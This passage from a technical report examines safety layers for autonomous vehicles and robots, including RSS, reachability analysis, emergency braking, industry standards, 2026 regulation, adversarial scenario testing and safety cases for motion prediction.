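Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). In the worst case, the ego vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, covering 10.4 metres and reaching 21.5 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

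When the gap falls below the minimum, the ego vehicle must react within the response time, then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. This prevents a rear-end collision because the minimum distance allows for the hardest braking assumed for the vehicle ahead. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to confirm the result for movement along the lane, and derived Python code from the verified model in a way that preserves the proof.

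RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only when both distances are too small. Further rules cover cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes caused by other people's mistakes. The system calculates a limit for each nearby road user and applies the strictest, so it does not need a joint forecast of the scene.

This helps most against missed conflicts. If an attacker hides a lane change from the predictor, the car still has to respond once the measured sideways distance becomes unsafe. RSS offers much less protection against false conflicts. It requires minimum braking in danger, but otherwise lets the planner brake at any time, up to the maximum that following drivers should expect. With the limits in the example, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² for a falsely predicted lane change breaks no rule, even if the driver behind is too close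 to stop in time.

### Computing every legal position

Reachability analysis calculates all the states that a system can reach within a given time. Suppose another car is travelling at 15 m/s, and its driver can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The table gives the range of distances the car could travel.

| Time | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Longest distance under a 15 m/s speed limit |
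|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 11 m | 16.5 m | 15 m |
| 2 s | 14.1 m | 36 m | 30 m |
| 3 s | 14.1 m | 58.5 m | 45 m |

A safety layer based on reachable sets treats every position another agent could reach as occupied, whereas a predictor would choose one or a few of them. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) call the ego vehicle safe if the space it may occupy never overlaps the space that others may occupy. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

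Traffic rules make the sets smaller, as the speed limit does in the table. But removing only the illegal positions can leave the sets too large, because a car may be able to reach some legal positions only by overtaking illegally. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) calculates the set of legal behaviours directly for a road with a no-passing sign. The resulting region is smaller, which gives the planner more room, but it still covers everything another driver may legally do.

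The ego vehicle must also always have somewhere to go. The planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre ready in roughly this way:

1. Calculate the space that other road users could occupy.
2. Take the next stretch of the intended path and add a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state, such as a stop.
3. If the whole path stays clear of the occupied space, drive the next stretch and save the manoeuvre.
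4. If it does not, change the intended path and check again.
5. If no path passes, carry out the manoeuvre saved in the previous cycle.

The saved manoeuvre remains valid because the earlier calculation already included every legal action by the others.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, applied this approach to urban traffic. They aim for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. In critical scenes recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users. This is strong evidence that the layer can compensate for a bad planner, and a planner that ignores everyone else is a harsher test than one that occasionally gets a forecast wrong.

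*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) also reports over a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series car. The vehicles and pedestrians it had to avoid were simulated, so the tests show that the layer can control a real car in real time but provide less evidence about errors in detecting real people. BMW helped fund the work.

Researchers have since used the method to check a large language model's driving decisions. *SanDRA* (2025) uses predicted paths to account for interactions with other road users, but relies on reachable sets and fail-safe manoeuvres for safety. Its guarantee also covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and vehicle models.

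### When a person departs from the model

Traffic rules put few limits on how people walk across a room. Someone who can walk at 1 m/s in any direction may be anywhere within 3 metres after three seconds, and an indoor robot that had to avoid that whole area could have no path left. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) therefore keep a model of where the person is going, but widen its predictions when her movements stop matching it.

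In their main example, the model assumes that people prefer short routes to a known goal:

probability of a step ∝ exp(−β × total distance to the goal if the person takes that step)

β is the robot's confidence in the model. The model predicts an almost direct walk to the goal when β is high, and gives all steps about the same probability when β is near zero.

Suppose a person is 5 metres from her goal and can step 1 metre forward, left, right or back. Her total walk is 5 metres if she steps forward, 6.1 metres if she steps to either side and 7 metres if she steps back. The probability that she steps left is about 1 in 59,000 with β = 10 and 25% with β = 0.05. If the robot initially gives both values equal weight, one step to the left reduces the weight of β = 10 to less than 0.01%, while one step forward raises it only to 79%. The robot therefore loses confidence much faster than it gains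 it. The actual system uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. When people walked straight to a known goal, the adaptive method did about as well as two versions with fixed confidence. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive method almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to them. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three methods kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. They also flew a small real quadcopter around a person.

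The walkers in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter, and an infrared motion-capture system measured their positions far more precisely than a robot's own sensors normally would. The planner also applies its 1% limit on collision risk to each moment separately, so the total risk can exceed 1%. Ten independent moments with a 1% risk each would give a total risk of 9.6%. Successive risks are not independent when a person moves continuously, so the true figure should be lower, and Fisac and colleagues argue that replanning reduces it further.

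This method depends on the forecast more than RSS or reachable sets do. If someone walks predictably and then suddenly steps in front of the robot, the method assigns full confidence to its forecast until that step. A person can also make the robot give way repeatedly by walking erratically. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work and aims to speed up the calculation.

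### Emergency braking as a backstop

Automatic emergency braking, common in ordinary cars, is a narrower kind of safety layer. It typically brakes when the measured distance and closing speed indicate that a collision is imminent. Braking late limits false alarms but may only reduce the severity of the collision. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle needs 25 metres to stop at 8 m/s². If it starts braking 20 metres away, one second before it would otherwise hit the obstacle, it still hits at 8.9 m/s, with a fifth of its original kinetic energy.

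Even this reduction can save a life, and the system can work when the main software has failed completely. But it has to be switched on, and Uber had disabled Volvo's system before the Tempe crash. Braking also cannot help a car that has already stopped in another vehicle's path.

A system can brake earlier if it brakes gently at first. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the developers of RSS, proposes a preventive braking system for human drivers, with a mathematical guarantee that applies when everyone follows the RSS rules. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a reference model of driver behaviour that also brakes gradually. The model checks whether the car could stop if the other vehicle braked hard, and separately whether a collision is imminent. This gradual response is closer to human braking than an abrupt switch from "safe"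 to "unsafe", and a false alarm at the gentle stage would endanger the driver behind less than sudden hard braking.

### How independent are the checks?

The checks are most independent of the predictor when an attacker causes a false forecast by driving a crafted path, because the sensors still measure the attacking car's real position and speed, which RSS and reachable sets use. An attack on the sensors or tracker can cause errors in both the predictor and the safety layer. Suppose the car ahead in the RSS example is travelling at 15 m/s, but the tracker reports 20 m/s. The safety layer then calculates a minimum distance of 43.2 metres instead of 54.1 metres, which allows the car to drive 10.9 metres too close.

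Classification errors can also affect both the forecast and the safety check. RSS uses different limits and priorities for vehicles and pedestrians. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman, so an RSS layer that relied on the same classes might have switched from one wrong set of rules to another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to reduce sensing errors with three subsystems that use different technologies and take a majority vote. If each has a probability p of missing a danger in an hour of driving, and the same probability of reporting a false one, then

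probability of a dangerous error ≤ 6 × c × p²

where c is 1 if the failures are independent and larger if they tend to occur together. With c = 1, a p of about 1.3 in 100,000 is enough to meet their target of one error in a billion hours. If the subsystems always fail together, the same p allows an error about every 38,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that bad weather affects both cameras and lidar, but argue that cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to report objects that are not there.

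That argument is weaker for learned components. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that they often share design faults, which duplication does not remove, and recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor. It applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. Extending the idea to perception addresses the objection more directly than adding another check on the planner's output, because such a check is only as good as its list of objects.

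The assumed limits on other people's behaviour are a separate weakness. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that RSS and Althoff's reachable sets both exclude behaviour for which the other party would be solely responsible. Some exclusion is necessary, since a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop every neighbour from hitting it. But under RSS, a car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red one will stay on the pavement. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. RSS also allows the car to assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out. The proofs only concern who causes a collision, so they do not rule out the hazard to these pedestrians.

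When another driver breaks the rules, RSS requires the ego vehicle to avoid the collision if it can do so without causing another. To choose an evasive manoeuvre, RSS assumes that the other vehicle will keep its present acceleration, which is itself a simple forecast. An error of 0.5 m/s² in the measured acceleration shifts the predicted position by 2.25 metres after three seconds.

Cruise's 2022 crash in San Francisco combined several of these problems. The reflexive planner, the safety layer that overrode the normal plan, braked because of a wrong prediction that an oncoming car would turn right. Reachable sets might not have prevented this. The car drove straight on from a lane reserved for buses and right turns. If the calculation excluded illegal movements, it would have left out that path, unless the system stopped assuming, once the driver was speeding, that he would obey the rules.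 Cruise describes the remedy as an improvement in "predictive performance", so it repaired the safety layer's failure partly by improving the predictor.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise cars and 10 crashes to which the cars contributed, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The count of hard-braking events includes justified braking, and the document does not say how often the reflexive planner caused the braking. In August 2024, Cruise recalled its software because it could make cars brake unexpectedly, for example when it wrongly predicted the path of someone following closely. NHTSA closed its investigation after Cruise presented data showing fewer such events with updated software.

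### Caution and progress

The chosen limits largely determine whether a car with such a layer can drive normally. The table applies the RSS formula to two cars travelling at the same speed, using the response time and acceleration from the earlier example.

| Own braking | Braking ahead | Distance at 20 m/s | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14.3 m | 21.1 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.9 m | 41.8 m |
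| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 83.2 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 94.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 68.2 m | 139.4 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that motorway drivers at 30 m/s often keep less than 45 metres from the car ahead. Other drivers would tend to cut into an 83-metre gap, and the car would have to slow down each time to restore it. A 21-metre gap would fit in with traffic, but it would be safe only if the car could reliably brake as hard as the one ahead, which it might not manage on a wet road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, because the limits determine what drivers may assume about one another.

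Reachable sets involve a similar choice. A gentle fail-safe manoeuvre takes longer, so the system has to calculate further ahead, where the sets are larger and more likely to block the car's path. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) also objects that the traffic rules in such systems are mostly limited to driving direction and safe distance, and that adjusting the time covered to keep the sets small makes planning brittle. It proposes preparing a strategy that responds to what others do, instead of a single path that avoids everything they might do. A car approaching a merging vehicle could then continue for another half-second if it would still have a safe response whether the other driver merged or waited.

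Defenders reply that their methods do not make a car too cautious. The developers of RSS rejected rules that would make a car block traffic. Pek reports that tests with recorded traffic did not show overly cautious behaviour, and that users of an adaptive cruise control system with the safety layer felt safer and more comfortable. In TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff says that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. These results contradict the claim that reachable sets must immobilise a car, but they come from the method's developers, and tests with recorded traffic cannot show whether other drivers would exploit the larger gaps a cautious car leaves.

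A safety layer that prevents collisions can still leave the passenger stranded. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing safety filters mainly check collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. It adds checks that the vehicle can still complete its route within its remaining budget and without entering restricted areas.

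Little public evidence shows how well such layers work in commercial fleets. Waymo said in 2025 that a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory, and Torc puts fixed rules around its learned software, but neither appears to have published how often these checks intervene or are wrong. Recalls show that whatever checks the cars had were sometimes insufficient. A distance rule based on measured position and speed should have made the two Waymo cars brake for the towed pickup they hit in 2023. In the 2025 Zoox crash, a reachable set for the car creeping out of the driveway would have included the possibility that it would stop.

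## Standards, scenario testing and the safety case

A developer who relies on a safety layer must convince regulators and customers that it works. The main industry standards sort hazards by cause, and a crafted path that obeys traffic law does not clearly belong to any of their categories.

### Faults, weak performance and attacks

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. But a predictor that forecasts a false lane change after observing a crafted path may be working as built, without any fault of the kind the standard covers.

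ISO 21448 (2022), known as SOTIF for "safety of the intended functionality", covers systems that have no fault but do not perform well enough. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual manoeuvre, and improve the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. An unsteady driver who accidentally misleads a predictor clearly falls within the standard's scope. The risk estimate depends on how often a condition occurs, so a deliberate attack undermines it. If ordinary drivers produce a certain misleading path once in 10 million hours, a developer might accept the risk, but someone who knows the path can drive it every day. The standard leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards.

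ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity threats to vehicles, and UN Regulation 155 makes a cybersecurity management system a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. Engineers list what an attacker could compromise, how, and how difficult it would be. Poisoned training data and altered maps fit this process well. An attacker can also mislead the motion predictor just by driving in a particular way, without breaking into anything. Engineers could include this in their threat analysis, but a process built around protecting data, software and communications does not naturally lead them to it.

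EU law divides the problem in a similar way. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines functional safety in terms of malfunctions and operational safety in terms of hazards that arise without a system fault, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors" by other road users. Its cybersecurity clause requires protection from "unauthorised access" under Regulation 155. Crafted driving involves no unauthorised access, but it could come under operational safety if it counts as foreseeable misuse. Researchers have published such attacks since 2022, so it is hard to call them unforeseeable, although a manufacturer could argue that nobody has confirmed one on a public road.

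### What the newer standards add

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends ISO 26262 and SOTIF to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, testing, the argument that a learned component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. Developers can present evidence about a predictor's robustness within this framework, but it does not set a maximum acceptable forecast error.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. UL 4600 covers prediction as a separate topic, alongside perception and planning, so a developer who follows the standard must address prediction but can choose the tests and thresholds.

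IEEE 2846 (2022) identifies which assumptions a car's safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake or how fast they might move sideways, but leaves the numerical limits to developers and regulators. Safety layers like RSS depend on these limits.

For robots, ISO 3691-4 (2023) covers driverless industrial trucks. It relies mainly on detecting people in the truck's path and stopping before contact, so a wrong forecast matters less if detection works. ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots and robots that carry people. Neither was written for a delivery robot on a public pavement, where the people it meets are neither trained workers nor its users.

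### The law in December 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum voted twice on identical rules because countries belong to two different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle that one member country approves can be sold in the others without further checks. The United Nations (2026) sent its members the draft, Regulation 185, on 30 July. It is not yet in force, but counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

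The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, adds that authorities would assess whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible. The closest the meeting reports come to prediction is an annex table of pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviours, mentioned in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). SOTIF assessment and end-to-end systems are still on the working group's agenda for 7 to 11 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary.

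The US belongs to the other agreement, from 1998, which lets each country decide how to bring the rules into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the main parts of the draft, and none is specifically about prediction or adversarial robustness. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a defect appears. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that federal agencies continued to reduce the burden on manufacturers in the first half of the year. NHTSA has also asked to renew crash reporting for automated vehicles, but with lighter requirements.

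A binding European Commission regulation already requires an automated car to show "anticipatory behaviour", for example towards pedestrians who may be hidden from view and vehicles that cut in. This comes close to requiring good prediction, but it applies to the car's behaviour. Manufacturers do not have to report forecast errors separately, and the performance requirements do not mention adversarial inputs. The regulation also defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than with a human driver, so a car that is safe on average could stay within that limit despite one severe weakness in its predictor.

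*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March. According to draft text on the legal database Europalov, the changes adapt several definitions to the UN rules and add requirements for automated parking. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 lists adversarial examples among the attacks that makers of high-risk systems must guard against where appropriate. That duty does not apply directly to cars, but the Commission must take it into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

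Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself sets no test for prediction. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, which the meeting report does not list.

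None of these five sets of rules appears to limit forecast error or require testing with crafted paths. A regulator could still ask for such evidence when reviewing a safety case, particularly if SOTIF guidance under the UN rules comes to include it.

### Searching for dangerous scenarios

Adversarial scenario generation is a way to produce that evidence. Instead of waiting for a dangerous situation on the road, developers search for one in a simulator:

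1. Start with a recorded or generated traffic scene.
2. Change how one or more other agents move.
3. Let the automated car drive through the scene.
4. Score how close it came to a collision.
5. Use the score to choose the next change, and repeat.

AdvSim (2021) changes the paths of nearby vehicles within what a real vehicle can drive. It uses only the score and needs no access to the driving software, an approach Cao and colleagues criticise as slow and unreliable. STRIVE (2022) trains a model of traffic that represents a whole scene as a list of numbers, then adjusts the numbers until the scene they produce leads to a collision. Cao and colleagues show examples in which STRIVE's vehicles drive on the wrong side of the road, even though learning from real traffic should make the model's scenes look natural. They argue that such models have trouble with rare events because the recordings they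 learn from contain almost none.

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most likely way to fail:

maximise: sum over time steps of log p(disturbance), among sequences that end in a failure

A disturbance might be a pedestrian's sudden change of speed or an error in a sensor reading. Suppose disturbances follow a normal distribution, and a crash can result from either one disturbance of 4 standard deviations or four of 1.5 each. Relative to an undisturbed run, the log-probability is −4² / 2 = −8 for the first case and −4 × 1.5² / 2 = −4.5 for the second. The search selects the second because it is about 33 times as likely. Several small disturbances can therefore be a more realistic danger than one extreme disturbance.

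Newer methods differ mainly in what they search over. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a generative model steers one hostile vehicle while the automated car reacts to it, so the danger develops from their interaction. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) searches over the starting scene and leaves the other agents' behaviour model unchanged, which may reveal failures that occur without aggressive driving. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) searches with a simpler copy of a camera-based driving model, then tests the real model on photorealistic video of the dangerous scenes. Attacks only partly transfer between models, so a failure of the copy counts only if the real model fails too.

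Most of these methods test the whole driving system, so a collision alone does not show which part failed. To find out whether prediction was responsible, a tester could repeat the scene but give the planner the other agents' true future paths. If the collision no longer happens, the forecast was probably a necessary cause. If it still happens, the planner may be at fault, or the crash may have been unavoidable.

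### Why a found failure gives no failure rate

If a search runs 10,000 scenes and finds 200 collisions, the 2% is not an estimate of the car's crash rate in real traffic, because the search deliberately chose dangerous scenes. A better search would find more collisions for the same car, and a search that finds none may have been a poor one.

Importance sampling can turn such results into a rate if the tester knows how much more common each scene was in the test than on the road:

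estimated rate = (1 / number of runs) × sum over failures of (real probability of the scene / its probability in the test)

If a test produces 200 collisions in 10,000 scenes, and every collision involved a scene that the test made 1,000 times as common as it is in traffic, the estimated rate is 200 / (10,000 × 1,000), or one collision in 50,000 scenes. If those scenes are really ten times as common in traffic as the tester believed, the true collision rate is also ten times the estimate. For driving crafted as an attack, the real probability depends on whether anyone decides to attack, and testers cannot learn that from traffic recordings.

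### How researchers judge realism

More dangerous scenes are often less plausible, and a developer learns little from a failure in an impossible scene. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* calls balancing danger and plausibility the field's central challenge.

One approach is to compare the generated driving with recordings. *SaFeR* (2026) measures how far the hostile vehicle's speeds and accelerations depart from recorded ones, and reports smaller departures than for the methods it was compared with. This measure can miss the pattern that Zhang and colleagues noticed in adversarial histories. A score that ignores the order of accelerations cannot distinguish a car that speeds up for three seconds and then slows down for three from one that alternates between the two every second, because both have the same set of accelerations.

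Another approach is to check that the automated car could have avoided the collision. STRIVE keeps a scene only if it finds a safe path for the car. According to *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), A2CoST runs a similar check by fixing the hostile vehicles' movements and searching for a path that avoids the collision, while some other recent methods have no test for accepting a scene. In the paper's own method, a language model drafts a formal description of the scene and a separate program checks that the result matches the description. The evaluation then checks independently whether the collision was avoidable.

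A safe path that a computer finds afterwards may not have been a reasonable choice at the time. If a hidden pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. Slowing down two seconds earlier could have prevented it, but the car would have needed a reason to slow down. A fair test should therefore give the car only the information it would have had.

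### What road mileage can prove

Road driving avoids the question of realism but provides few rare events. If events occur independently at a rate r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

With no events in n miles, a developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. One event raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

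Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. If a kind of event never occurred in 200 million miles, the upper confidence limit on its rate is 1.5 per 100 million miles. The death rate from all crashes on US roads is lower, at a little over one per 100 million miles. Driving 200 million miles without a particular kind of fatal crash therefore would not prove that the cars' death rate from that kind of crash is lower than human drivers' death rate from all crashes.

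The limit also applies only to the software and roads in the sample. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, each version covers 24 million miles, which gives a limit of one event per 8 million miles. Evidence from earlier versions is still relevant, but the developer has to argue that the update did not make the software less safe. Updates introduced several of the recalled faults.

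Safety in rare situations is even harder to establish from mileage. Suppose cars meet a badly towed vehicle once in 10 million miles. In 200 million miles they would meet about 20, and if they handled all 20 safely, the chance of failing the next time could still be as high as 14%. Mileage is even weaker evidence of safety against attacks. A record without attacks may only mean that nobody tried, and the number of attacks could rise quickly if someone published a method that works.

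### A safety case for prediction

A safety case can divide the problem into parts that are easier to test. Suppose the claim is that wrong forecasts will cause less than one injury collision per 100 million hours of driving in the approved area. The supporting part of the case might look as follows.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the traffic in the area | Number of scenes and forecast error for each kind of situation | Situations nobody thought to count |
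| Small, drivable changes do not cause dangerous forecasts | Attacks that take the defences into account, certified bounds | A better attack, or changes larger than the certified ones |
| The planner and safety layer tolerate wrong forecasts | Closed-loop tests with false and missed conflicts, repeated without the attack | Sensor or tracking errors that affect both the forecast and the safety layer |
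| The company notices bad forecasts in use and responds | Alarm tests, stored forecasts, reports of near misses | Late alarms, or records that leave out the forecast |

Suppose a car meets a potentially misleading movement once every 100 hours. The predictor makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100 such cases, the planner fails to absorb 1 in 50 of those errors, and the safety layer misses 1 in 200 of the remaining errors. This gives one collision in 100 × 100 × 50 × 200 = 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need about 300 million hours without a collision to show that rate by driving alone. Checking the three probabilities separately would take only about 300, 150 and 600 tests without a failure, and all three limits would hold together with at least 85% confidence.

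The saving depends on testing each part under the right conditions. The safety layer must be tested on scenes where the predictor and the planner have both already failed, because the tracker may also be wrong in those scenes. If the layer fails in 1 in 10 of these scenes instead of 1 in 200, a collision will occur every 5 million hours.

An attacker changes the calculation more drastically. If he has a path that always misleads the predictor, the first two numbers drop out of the calculation, and he succeeds once in 50 × 200 = 10,000 attempts. Even this underestimates the risk, because he can also choose a path that exploits the planner.

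Robustness is the weakest sub-claim in the safety case, because failed attacks are weak evidence of it and the strictest certificates cover only very small changes. A developer would do better to assume that someone can mislead the predictor, and to rely mostly on evidence about the planner and safety layer. Closed-loop tests can measure how well those work if the attacks target the whole system.

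Monitoring could also be improved by recording the software's forecasts. The European Commission requires automated cars to record events such as the start of emergency braking, with the reason "as appropriate", but does not list forecasts among the data. Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to NHTSA, asks for crash reports to include the miles driven, system failures and any remote assistance, but not forecasts. Without stored forecasts, investigators may be unable to tell a prediction error from a planning error.

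The company that writes a safety case also chooses its tests and thresholds. Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". For prediction, a reviewer would need to run new attacks on the complete system, because the developer's tests include only the attacks the developer thought of.
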